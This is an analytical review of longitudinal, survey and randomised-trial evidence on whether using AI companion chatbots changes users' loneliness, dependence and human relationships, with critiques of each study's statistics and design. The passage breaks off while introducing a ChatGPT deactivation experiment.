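# How AI Companion Use Changes Users' Preferences and Relationships: The Longitudinal Evidence

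## AI companions and how researchers follow their users over time

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for company, emotional support or romance, whether or not its maker intended that use. Some apps are sold for this purpose, such as Replika, released in 2017, which gives each user a character that stays the same between conversations, and Character.AI, which offers many invented characters. Many more people use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, which they may well have first used for something else. In 2023, researchers began to follow such users for weeks or months at a time to find out whether regular use changes what people want and how they relate to other people.

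*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) traces conversational programs to ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum developed in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist by rephrasing whatever the user typed. ELIZA was crude, but some people who tried it felt that it understood them and asked for time alone with it. Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa followed in the 2010s, and people mostly used them for simple tasks. Smith and colleagues, who study close relationships, include general chatbots in their analysis because some people use them to meet social needs, but they leave out products with a narrow service role. Voice assistants are still relevant because people have lived with them for longer than with any modern chatbot.

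### How many people use them

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) draws on a survey of 467 American and British adults who use AI socially. Of these, 74.9% named a general chatbot as their companion, 19.7% named a dedicated app, and the rest named a chatbot inside a social platform. A study of Replika users therefore covers only a minority of people who use AI socially, while a study of ChatGPT users includes many who never use it for company.

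Estimates of companion use range from 4% to 33%, probably mostly because surveys word their questions differently. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. It also found that 3% used Character.ai and 35% had a smart speaker. Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) classed 27% of American adult internet users as companion users, including 36% of those aged 18 to 29 and 14% of those over 65.

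The Elon team counted people as companion users if they had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, which included romantic chat and company when lonely but also personal advice and amusement. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, also defines AI companionship broadly, to include personal advice and role-play. Elon's definition includes people who would object to the label. Of its companion users, 53% said that their AI was not a friend, and one wrote that the idea of anything personal in it was "abhorrent". The 27% figure is better read as an upper limit on the share of people with an artificial friend.

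In Britain, too, far more people have tried an AI companion than use one daily. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 20.2% of 2,002 adults had ever used an AI companion such as Replika or Character.AI. Nearly a third of those users had done so only once or twice, and 7.6% did so daily, or about 1.5% of the whole sample. Even that 1.5% may be too high, because the participants came from Prolific, an online pool of research volunteers, and 92.7% of them had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study that Enock and Margetts cite. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that a third of its sample of 2,028 UK adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support within the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily.

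Companion use looks more common among young people. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were for emotional support, advice or company, but that figure is a poor guide to how many people use Claude this way.

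At the rate of daily use Enock and Margetts report, a random sample of a thousand adults would include about fifteen daily users of companion platforms, too few to analyse. Researchers therefore recruit from user forums or ask people who were not using companions to start. Smith and colleagues note that most work in the field relies on small convenience samples or self-selected users.

### What might change

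The studies look for changes in emotional dependence, expectations of other people, and habits. Most measure emotional dependence as distress at losing access to the companion or a felt need to keep using it. Expectations are what a person thinks is reasonable to want from a friend or partner, such as agreement or an answer at two in the morning. Habits are what people do without much deliberation, such as opening the app while dinner cooks. The Elon survey provides a snapshot of each: 24% of companion users would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot", 39% agreed that AI understands them better than most people do, and 39% had used it to pass the time when bored or busy with something else.

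Any of these could be a change in a person's preferences but not in their values. Suppose a woman used to ring her sister after a bad day at work and now types to a chatbot instead. That is a preference shift, a measurable change in whom she would choose to confide in. She may care about her sister as much as before and have learnt only that the chatbot is available at midnight, when her sister is asleep. But if she no longer minds whether her sister knows what goes on in her life, she has stopped caring about something she valued for its own sake, and her values have changed. She would answer a questionnaire about whom she confides in the same way in both cases.

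Her change may also have happened gradually. Perhaps she first asked the chatbot how to word a message to her sister, then told it about the bad days when her sister was out, then began telling it first, and eventually stopped calling her sister. She accepted each step as it came, which is stepwise acceptance. Endorsement of the end state is different, because it would mean that she considers the whole change and approves of it. She might have refused that change if someone had described it to her at the start. She might also approve of it now, but by standards that the steps helped to form. Whether accepting each step amounts to endorsing the whole change is partly a philosophical question, but it also depends on facts about users that a study would have to collect at the right moments.

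### Four ways to study users

A survey that questions people only once can show, with a good sample, how common something is and what goes along with it. Gallup's respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than the others. Gault reports that the researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led people to AI, whether AI had affected their social lives, or whether other circumstances explained the link. A one-off survey has this limitation even when its participants are long-term users. Those in *Self-Expansion Through AI* had kept their companion for 19 months on average, but they answered the questionnaire once, and the sample did not include anyone who had tried a companion and dropped it after a week.

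Asking users how chatbots have affected their relationships also doesn't help much, because to answer correctly they would have to know how those relationships would have gone without the chatbot. When Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users, 72% said that chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships with other people, 13% reported some help, and 15% reported some harm.

In a panel study researchers return to the same people, who go on choosing their own level of use. The simplest analysis predicts loneliness at the second measurement from loneliness and use at the first:

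loneliness₂ = a + b × loneliness₁ + c × use₁ + error

If c is above zero, heavier users ended up lonelier than lighter users who had started out equally lonely. Researchers can also reverse the equation to test whether loneliness predicts later use. Following people over time establishes the order of events, since loneliness that first appears in June cannot have caused chatbot use in March. But something else could still have caused both. Someone whose marriage is failing in March may start talking to a chatbot then and become lonely only by June, which would raise c even if the chatbot had no effect. This problem is called selection, meaning that users may have differed from non-users before they began. Measuring more about people at the start reduces the problem, but only for the differences that researchers measure.

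A randomised trial removes selection by randomly assigning what people use, or how much they use it. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so if they differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the assignment caused the difference. The trial measures the effect of assigned use, which may not be the same as the effect of chosen use. In one study that Smith and colleagues describe, people with little experience of companion chatbots followed instructions to have a personal conversation with ChatGPT every day for four weeks. That is quite different from seeking out a companion after a bereavement. Four weeks is also a short time for values to change. The result depends on what the comparison group does as well, because talking to a chatbot might help someone more than spending the evening with nothing to do, but less than phoning another person.

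In a deactivation experiment, researchers recruit existing users and pay a randomly chosen group to stop for a while. Economists had earlier done this with Facebook. Unlike a trial with newcomers, this design can include people whose habits have already formed. But the effect of stopping is not necessarily the reverse of the effect of having started. A user who feels wretched in the first week without a companion may be showing dependence, or may simply have lost something good. Some participants will switch to another chatbot. The most attached users may turn the money down, in which case the experiment would miss the people most important to study.

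By these standards, the peer-reviewed evidence was still weak in early 2026. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) graded 22 empirical studies by how well their designs could show the direction of an effect, and rated sixteen low, six moderate and none high. Yan did the grading alone. The review also excluded preprints, and several of the trials first appeared as preprints, so the tally understates the evidence now available.

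### What the scores mean

The standard measure of loneliness is the UCLA loneliness scale, which psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, first published in 1978. The current full version has 20 questions, answered on a scale from "never" to "always", and gives a total score between 20 and 80. Many studies use a short form with three questions, on how often the respondent lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated. None of the three contains the word "lonely", which people are often reluctant to apply to themselves. The scale is limited for studying AI companions because it does not distinguish companionship with people from companionship with a chatbot. If a chatbot makes someone feel less short of companionship, their score falls by the same amount whether or not they have seen a friend all month.

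Single questions are cheaper and easier to understand, but their results vary with the wording. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's (2026) summary of the Elon survey, 38% of companion users agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI. Asked how they would feel if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it "a lot" and 36% said they would not miss it at all. A single question can also measure something other than attachment. Zimmermann's *New Youth Research Identifies Signs of AI Dependency* reports that 80% of American children aged 9 to 17 said a month without AI would not be hard, but 42% of daily users said it would be. A child who relies on AI for homework every night could give that second answer without feeling any attachment to it.

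Dependence scales combine several such questions, but different scales measure different things under the same name. Yan compares ten instruments and finds three kinds of content: loss of control and harm, as in addiction research; emotional closeness; and handing mental work over to the AI. One scale, AIDep-22, combines all three, so a grieving widower and an overworked student might get the same total for different reasons. Yan would reserve the word "dependence" for cases with impaired control or harm to the person's life, so a high score on an attachment scale would not be enough. Many studies apply a less strict test.

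Since scales differ in length, researchers usually convert results into a standardised effect. The commonest, Cohen's d, is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If scores on the 20-to-80 loneliness scale have a standard deviation of 10, an effect of d = 0.2 means that the groups' average scores end up two points apart, which is conventionally considered small. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the lonelier group scores higher than 58% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Nobody would notice such a difference in a friend, but it can still matter across a population. If 10% of people are above some threshold for severe loneliness and everybody's score rises by 0.2 standard deviations, about 14%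 will be above it.

An average effect of 0.2 can also arise in very different ways. Everyone may have changed a little, or a tenth of the group may have changed a great deal while the rest stayed the same, and for a question about dependence that difference is most of what matters. A trial needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting d = 0.2 at the usual significance level, so a null result from a trial with 50 per group is weak evidence that there is no effect. Panel studies generally report the standardised form of the coefficient c from the equation above, which can't be compared directly with d.

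There are four competing explanations of the evidence, and more than one could fit the same user. Companions may meet a need for company that nobody else was meeting, and leave human relationships unchanged. They may displace people, as users spend time with them and confide in them instead of friends and family. Repeated use may create dependence, so that users keep wanting the companion after they have stopped getting much from it. Or the studies may mostly reflect who chooses to use companions, in which case the lonely users would have been about as lonely without them.

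## The view that companions meet a need and leave human relationships intact

Psychologists usually define loneliness as the gap between the social contact a person has and the contact they want. On one view, AI companions narrow that gap when nobody else would, and leave friendships unchanged. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, make the fullest case for the claim about loneliness. They argue that earlier technical remedies such as robot pets had mixed results, and that programmes in which people provide the company are hard to offer to millions. Most companion apps offer basic conversation free, including to people who live in remote places or can't easily leave home.

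Many users say that the apps help. De Freitas and colleagues collected 14,440 App Store reviews of Replika and found that 19.5% mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's reviews. Of the Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness, 89% were positive. This is weak evidence, since people who got nothing from an app may delete it without writing a review. De Freitas and colleagues also warn against inferring cause and effect from the ratings.

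The claim that companions leave human relationships intact rests mostly on the lack of proof of harm. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (2026), a literature review, reports that displacement and dependency-like use have been documented in some groups of users but not yet measured as causal effects across the population. Supporters are also more cautious about this claim. In an essay published by To Vima, a researcher who had tested companion apps wrote that the best of them "really do work—and work well", but that nobody yet knew whether they would isolate people from real-world relationships.

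### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

In April 2023, De Freitas and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Just before and after, participants answered the three-question loneliness scale, which used a 100-point range.

| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
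| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Chatting with a chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by 6.8 points with the AI companion and 7.1 with a person, while the smaller drop with YouTube was not statistically significant. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the companion worked about as well as a person, but the groups were too small for a precise comparison. The 95% confidence interval implied by their test statistics for the difference between the two drops runs from about six points in the chatbot's favour to seven in the person's, so either could have been twice as effective as the other. The person was also a stranger chatting by text, so this is a poor test of whether a companion can match a friend.

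The sample had problems too. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 recruits for failing a comprehension question, apparently because its wording confused them, though the results held when these recruits were included. The third row of the table covers only the 37% who believed the chatbot was human, so that group was no longer formed by random assignment.

Before the chat, participants also predicted how lonely and disconnected they would feel afterwards. Those about to talk to the AI expected a score of 43.6 and ended up at 34.5, while those who talked to a person predicted their feelings fairly accurately. Participants underestimated the benefit of YouTube by nearly as much (45.1 expected, 36.8 actual), so the error may have little to do with AI. If people underestimate companions, some who would benefit may never try one. In a later study, one group predicted an average drop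 of 4.4 points per session and another group experienced a drop of 5.9, a small difference that was not significant on any single day.

De Freitas and colleagues think that companions reduce loneliness mainly by making people feel heard, meaning understood and taken seriously. To test this, they randomly assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4 but given different instructions. A caring companion named Jessie reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, and a formal, task-focused assistant reduced it by 2.1. A third chatbot, which could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion, made no difference. Because the assignment was random, the instructions must have caused the gap between Jessie and the others.

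It is less certain that feeling heard was the reason. Participants rated Jessie 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard, compared with 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited chatbot. In a statistical model, these ratings accounted for more of the gap than ratings of the chatbots' competence did. But participants gave both ratings after the chat, and being in a better mood may have led them to rate the chatbot's listening more generously.

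### Whether the relief lasts

In their daily-session study in April 2024, De Freitas and colleagues asked one group to talk to a version of Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only answered the loneliness questions once a day. Among the 314 people who completed all seven chats, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it, a standardised effect of 0.20. Loneliness fell on all seven days, most sharply on the first.

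Loneliness fell after each session, but that doesn't show that the relief lasted. If the relief had built up, the chatbot users would have started their later sessions less lonely than people who had no chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues compare the control group only with the users' scores after a session, which is the comparison most favorable to the chatbot. Their published figures also allow a rough comparison with the users' scores before a session. The control group averaged about 36 for the week, almost the same as the users' 36.6 before their sessions, so the relief seems to have worn off by the next day.

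The control group also became less lonely over the week, by about 1.4 points a day, although its members only answered questions. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. Without a control group, researchers could easily have attributed this drop in loneliness to a chatbot.

The researchers have since described the result more narrowly. Their 2024 abstract said that a companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", while the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". The journal version also reports that neither distraction nor the chance to talk about oneself is enough to explain the effect. On its own, the week-long study could not separate the effect of a chatbot from that of any absorbing activity, because its control group spent under two minutes a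 day on its task.

Momentary relief is still worth having, because an hour of loneliness is unpleasant in itself. A single phone call to a friend might not make anyone less lonely a day later either. Some reports also describe longer-lasting gains. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness-oriented companion had better well-being than students without it. That app was designed to improve well-being, though, and may work differently from one that offers friendship or romance. PsyPost reports that students who used Replika showed larger decreases in loneliness than students who relied on standard psychological support activities.

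### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested whether companions affect human relationships. They randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The games make a better comparison than doing nothing because both tasks involve typing alone at a screen. Participants submitted time-stamped screenshots as proof and did their task on 6.6 days a week on average. Four times during the trial, they completed the 20-question loneliness scale and a social health scale covering friendships, family and their sense of belonging in their community.

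The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought their task had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and day 14, but not on day 21. The questions ask whether the person wants or needs company, support or someone to talk to "right now", so the higher scores could mean that the chatbot gave people an appetite for human contact, as a supporter might argue, or that they felt neglected. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word-game players. So people who had been paid to use Replika did not find it hard to stop.

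The null result on relationships is less reassuring than it looks, because only 155 people finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games. The smallest true difference that such a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

d ≈ 2.8 × √(1/78 + 1/77) ≈ 0.45

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, and 0.84, the extra margin that gives an 80% chance of crossing it. On a loneliness scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations is 4.5 points. If Replika had made people lonelier by 0.2 standard deviations, the trial would have missed it about three times in four. Adjusting for each person's starting score would have made smaller differences detectable, down to about 0.27 if, for instance, scores on day 1 and day 21 had a correlation of 0.8. Guingrich and Graziano instead compared the groups' scores at each survey. Their trial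 is decent evidence against a large effect on friendships within three weeks, in either direction, but it can't distinguish a small harm from no harm.

A French trial with about eighty times as many people found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, and those who talked to AI found the conversations pleasant. But they ended the month lonelier than the control group and had spent less time in person with friends and family. With about 6,000 people in each group, a trial can detect a difference as small as 0.05 standard deviations, so this finding and the null result from the much smaller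 Replika trial can both be right. The French result is direct evidence against the claim that companions leave human relationships intact, at least for people who talk to AI because a researcher asked them to.

### People who saw the chatbot as more human

Guingrich and Graziano did find that participants in the Replika group who attributed more human qualities to the chatbot reported larger effects on their social life and their relationships with family and friends, generally for the better. The correlation between seeing Replika as more human and reporting a more positive effect was 0.61 on day 7 and 0.71 on day 21.

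To explain this, Guingrich and Graziano used a mediation model, which estimates how much of the link between two variables runs through a third. People who wanted company more on day 1 tended to see Replika as more human (a coefficient of 0.54), and people who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships (0.30). Multiplying the two coefficients gives 0.16, so anthropomorphism accounts for a little over half of the total link between wanting company and reporting an effect (0.29).

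This result is correlational, even though it comes from a randomised trial. Participants were randomly assigned to use Replika, but how human it seemed to them depended on their own temperaments and experiences. They also answered both sets of questions in the same surveys. Someone who felt that Replika had helped might have come to see it as more human for that reason, and someone who tends to give emphatic answers would score high on both.

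The word-game group gives some reason to suspect the latter. Players who attributed more of a mind to the games also reported that the games had affected their relationships more, with a coefficient of 0.31, almost the same as for Replika. Attributing feelings to Wordle is unlikely to change how people get on with their families. People who saw Replika as more human also did not score differently on the social health scale, which asks about relationships without mentioning the chatbot. A better test would randomly assign people to more and less humanlike versions of the same chatbot.

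### Texting a fellow student

The main reply to this view comes from a University of British Columbia (UBC) trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2026. They recruited 296 first-term students, many of whom had just left their friends and family. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, they randomly assigned each student to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another first-year student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or writing one sentence about their day. The students completed the UCLA loneliness scale before the trial and on day 15, so the trial measured something closer to lasting loneliness than a score taken a few minutes after a chat would.

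Sam was a serious attempt at a good companion. Li told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that the team had drawn on decades of research into what makes a supportive friend. Sam asked follow-up questions, encouraged students when they had good news and could return to a topic from several days earlier.

404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted a peer, and by around 2% both among those who talked to the chatbot, Sam, and among those who wrote a daily sentence. Sam did reduce negative mood more than writing a daily sentence did, and Li described the chatbot to Hepburn as a "digital painkiller". The mood result fits with the relief that De Freitas and colleagues measured straight after a chat.

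The trial also suggests that feeling heard is not a sufficient explanation. Li and colleagues used a GPT model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations and found that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners. If receiving empathy were enough, Sam should have done better than the human partners. Students expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suspects that conversations with Sam lacked the chance to support someone in return. That is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly vary how much support the students could give.

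A simpler explanation is that the students in pairs made a new acquaintance. When Li's team left the chat rooms open for another week, 33% of the pairs carried on, compared with 14% of the students with Sam and 3% of those writing sentences. About a third of the students in pairs swapped contact details. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a fellow student can also invite someone to a study group or campus event.

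Petrova adds that the pairs met briefly in person before they began texting, which may have given them a head start over Sam. Most of the students were also not very lonely at the start, so they had little room to improve. With around a hundred people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between Sam and the daily sentence. The finding that Sam was no better is therefore fairly weak evidence that it had no lasting effect.

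How much the trial weakens this view depends on what a lonely person would otherwise be doing. A supporter could accept all of its results and reply that most people who are lonely at midnight don't have a willing fellow student to talk to instead. But a university, employer or health service that wants to reduce loneliness can often choose between offering a chatbot and introducing people to each other, and introductions cost very little. UBC Psychology says the trial does not show that chatbots are harmful, but the results do count against any claim that two weeks with a well-designed companion reduces loneliness much beyond the moment. A twelve-month panel study from the same laboratory linked more chatbot use to greater loneliness later.

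### Differences between users

Dunn thinks that companions may be more useful to isolated people, such as some of the elderly, than to students surrounded by company. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for companionship. After adjustment for health, household and digital circumstances, these users scored 1.2 points lower than non-users on a three-question loneliness scale that normally runs from 3 to 9. The difference was larger among people with relatively few social ties (1.6 points) than among those with relatively many (0.7 points), which is consistent with Dunn's view.

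Among Gallup's young respondents, by contrast, those who used AI as a friend were the lonelier group. Age might explain the difference, but so might selection, since older people who are curious and confident enough to take up a chatbot may have been less lonely from the start. The loneliness scale also doesn't distinguish a chatbot's company from a person's, which may have lowered the users' scores. Even among the 168 users in Guangzhou, those more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier.

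Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 people who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. Use did not directly predict loneliness after they accounted for other factors, such as neuroticism and social network size. An algorithm then sorted the users into seven profiles, some of which combined chatbot use with greater social confidence and others with a risk of further isolation. However, loneliness was one of the measures used to define the profiles, so differences in loneliness between them are expected, and the study surveyed people only once. Only 12% of the users said they first tried a chatbot for companionship. Far more had been curious about the technology, and for them the chatbot may never have been meeting a need for company.

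A trial can test such differences better, but doing so takes many more people than measuring an average effect. Guingrich and Graziano compared 31 Replika users they classed as psychologically vulnerable, based on measures such as loneliness and self-esteem, with the other 47. The vulnerable users did not report larger effects on their relationships, but with groups of that size, the trial would have missed a difference of half a standard deviation about 40% of the time.

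The experimental evidence on older people is no better. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Without a control group, that decline means little, because loneliness also fell among people who only answered De Freitas's daily questions. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a meta-analysis, pools three randomised trials of chatbots and social robots with 95 people on each side. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so it includes an enormous benefit, no effect and serious harm.

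## The view that companions take time away from other people

The displacement hypothesis is that using a machine leaves people with less time for, or contact with, each other. In 1998 Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University asked whether the internet was making people less sociable, and he later co-wrote two of the main studies on whether AI does the same.

In its simplest form, the hypothesis is that people spend time with chatbots that they would otherwise have spent with other people. Someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every evening might otherwise have watched television, in which case they have lost no time with friends. But chatbots plausibly do replace some time with people, because a chatbot is often the easiest option for someone who wants to talk. It is available at any hour, and the user doesn't have to listen to anyone else's news in return.

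Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Living with AI Companions* that earlier communication technologies, such as the telephone, connected people to each other. If a woman talks to a chatbot instead of calling her sister, her sister loses a conversation too, and a survey of chatbot users would miss that loss. Zhang and colleagues suggest that if enough people did the same, whole communities could lose some of the trust and mutual help that social life sustains. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a possible vicious circle in which people with few friends turn to companions, see even less of other people, and become lonelier. Yutong Zhang calls companions a "social snack" that eases loneliness for a while but doesn't provide what a person needs in the long run.

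Chatbots could also displace human contact by giving practical help. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. Most were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. People used to get much of that help from each other, and asking a colleague how to word an awkward email gives two people a reason to talk. Users who ask a chatbot instead could lose some of that contact, even if they would never treat one as a friend. Chatbots could also increase contact by saving people time that they then spend with friends.

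Short studies of people who start using chatbots have mixed results. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial in which participants who spent more time per day with a chatbot ended up socialising slightly less (a standardised coefficient of −0.05). But participants chose how long to spend, so differences between heavier and lighter users could explain the link. Participants as a whole also socialised slightly less by the end, but every group used a chatbot, so the change could have been seasonal. By contrast, Guingrich and Graziano describe an exploratory five-week study in which active chatbot users came to like spending time with other people more.

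### A year with Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues followed people for much longer. Starting in September 2024, they surveyed 1,182 American Character.AI users who had used the app for over a month and talked to at least three of its characters. They surveyed 439 of them again after about 12 months, and the loss of the other 63% is a serious weakness.

The researchers' intensity scale combines daily chat time with statements such as "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available", so it measures attachment as well as hours. To measure companionship, they asked people why they used the app and had a language model classify people's descriptions of their relationship with its characters. Another scale measured how easy people found it to open up to a chatbot, which is not quite the same as how much they told it.

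The heavier users at the start were generally still the heavier users a year later. Someone who began one standard deviation above average in intensity was about 0.43 standard deviations above average at follow-up, other things being equal. But a quarter of those who returned for the follow-up (108 people) had stopped using the app altogether. Less intensive users were more likely to stop, while using the app mainly for companionship made no clear difference.

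Zhang and colleagues also report that people who used the app more intensively at the start used it more for companionship a year later (0.32) and found it easier to disclose personal things (0.28), even after adjustment for their starting levels of both. If this finding holds, it suggests that people who start using a chatbot for fun can end up relying on it for company.

The evidence for the spread to companionship is weaker than it looks from those numbers. At the start, participants had to choose a single main reason for using the app, but at follow-up they rated companionship on its own scale. Someone who used the app mostly for fun but also for company would have counted as a non-companion user at first, and could later appear to have become a companion user even if their use hadn't changed. The relationship descriptions avoid this problem because the researchers collected and classified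 them in much the same way both times. When the descriptions are used as the measure, the coefficient falls to 0.20.

Even the 0.20 estimate depends partly on the people who had stopped using the app, because the researchers scored their companionship as zero. Among the 331 people still using it, the estimate is 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.24. The estimate for the spread to disclosure depends less on those who had stopped, and is 0.19 among continuing users.

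### The path through in-person contact

To test displacement, Zhang and colleagues asked participants at follow-up how much time per day they had spent with other people in person over the past week. They also measured well-being in both surveys with six questions, on matters such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. In simplified form, their model has two equations, where the subscripts mark the first and second surveys:

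contact₂ = d × use₂ + controls

well-being₂ = r × well-being₁ + b × contact₂ + c × use₂ + controls

The indirect effect through contact is d multiplied by b. For intensity of use, d was −0.17 and b was 0.14, so the indirect effect was about −0.02. The results for companionship and disclosure were nearly the same. All three effects were statistically significant but tiny. If well-being scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points on their seven-point scale, a user one standard deviation above average in intensity would score about 0.03 points lower through this path.

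Lower in-person contact accounts for a little under 30% of the link Zhang and colleagues found between intensity of chatbot use and well-being. After they accounted for contact, a link of −0.06 remained, which was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean that contact had explained it. Among people still using the app, contact accounts for only about a sixth of the link. These coefficients don't support the abstract's statement that lower contact "mainly explained" the link.

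A bigger problem is that the first survey did not measure in-person contact, so the model can't separate people whose contact fell during the year from people whose contact had always been low. A shy person with few friends who started using Character.AI in 2023 and saw people as often as before would fit the displacement path. So would someone who lost their job a month before the second survey and then spent their free afternoons with a chatbot, because the question about contact included time with coworkers.

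The first survey's measures of use provide little evidence on this question. Baseline use had no significant direct link to later well-being once the model included follow-up use (coefficients of −0.03 or −0.04). Zhang and colleagues argue that early use matters because it leads to continued use, which is associated with lower well-being. They estimate this indirect effect at −0.03 for intensity and −0.02 for both disclosure and companionship as people described it. The effect was not significant for companionship as people's stated main reason for use.

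Their interpretation is possible. If early use did harm only by leading to later use, one would expect no direct link between early use and later well-being. But only the link between early and later use spans the year. People reported their later use and well-being in the same survey, so the link between those two can't show which came first. Someone who became unhappy in the tenth month and turned to a chatbot in the eleventh would produce the same result.

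Zhang and colleagues tried to address the timing by simulating use between the surveys as a weighted mixture of the two measurements plus random noise. The link with well-being stayed negative throughout, but it weakened as baseline use got more weight. The simulation adds no information about actual use between the surveys, and it can't supply the missing measure of earlier contact.

### An earlier survey of much the same people

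The Stanford group's earlier one-off survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Such selection could produce the path in the panel study even if companions took no time away from other people.

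The survey is not really independent evidence, because its sample very probably overlaps with the panel's. Both studies recruited American native English speakers through Prolific, set the same rules about experience, and paid $4 for a ten-minute survey. In the survey sample, 48.5% were men, 40.3% were single and 49.9% had used the app for over a year, compared with 48.1%, 40.6% and 49.5% of the panel at the start. The survey data run to January 2025, four months after the panel began recruiting.

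In the one-off survey, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, though those who used them mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower on the seven-point scale than other users with the same intensity of use. In the panel, more intensive use at follow-up was associated with slightly lower well-being. One likely reason the association between intensity and well-being reversed is that the panel analysis adjusts for how people felt a year earlier. Cheerful people may be keener on their hobbies, including chatbots, and a one-off survey can't separate that from an effect of use.

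One result in the earlier survey fits the previous view of companions at least as well as it fits displacement. Zhang and colleagues found that having a large social network was less strongly linked to well-being among intensive users, and they suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of friendship. But the same coefficient means that intensive use was more strongly linked to higher well-being among people with small networks. By my calculation, the link between intensive use and well-being is about 0.36 for someone one standard deviation below average in network size and 0.14 for someone one standard deviation above. Stanford HAI reports that intense use was linked to poor well-being among people with small networks, which is the reverse of what these coefficients imply.

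### Two weeks without AI assistants

Dora Zhao and colleagues ran a deactivation experiment, which handles selection much better. Zhao told Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, that many researchers had studied what happens when people start using AI, but her team wanted to know the effects of sustained use. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day.

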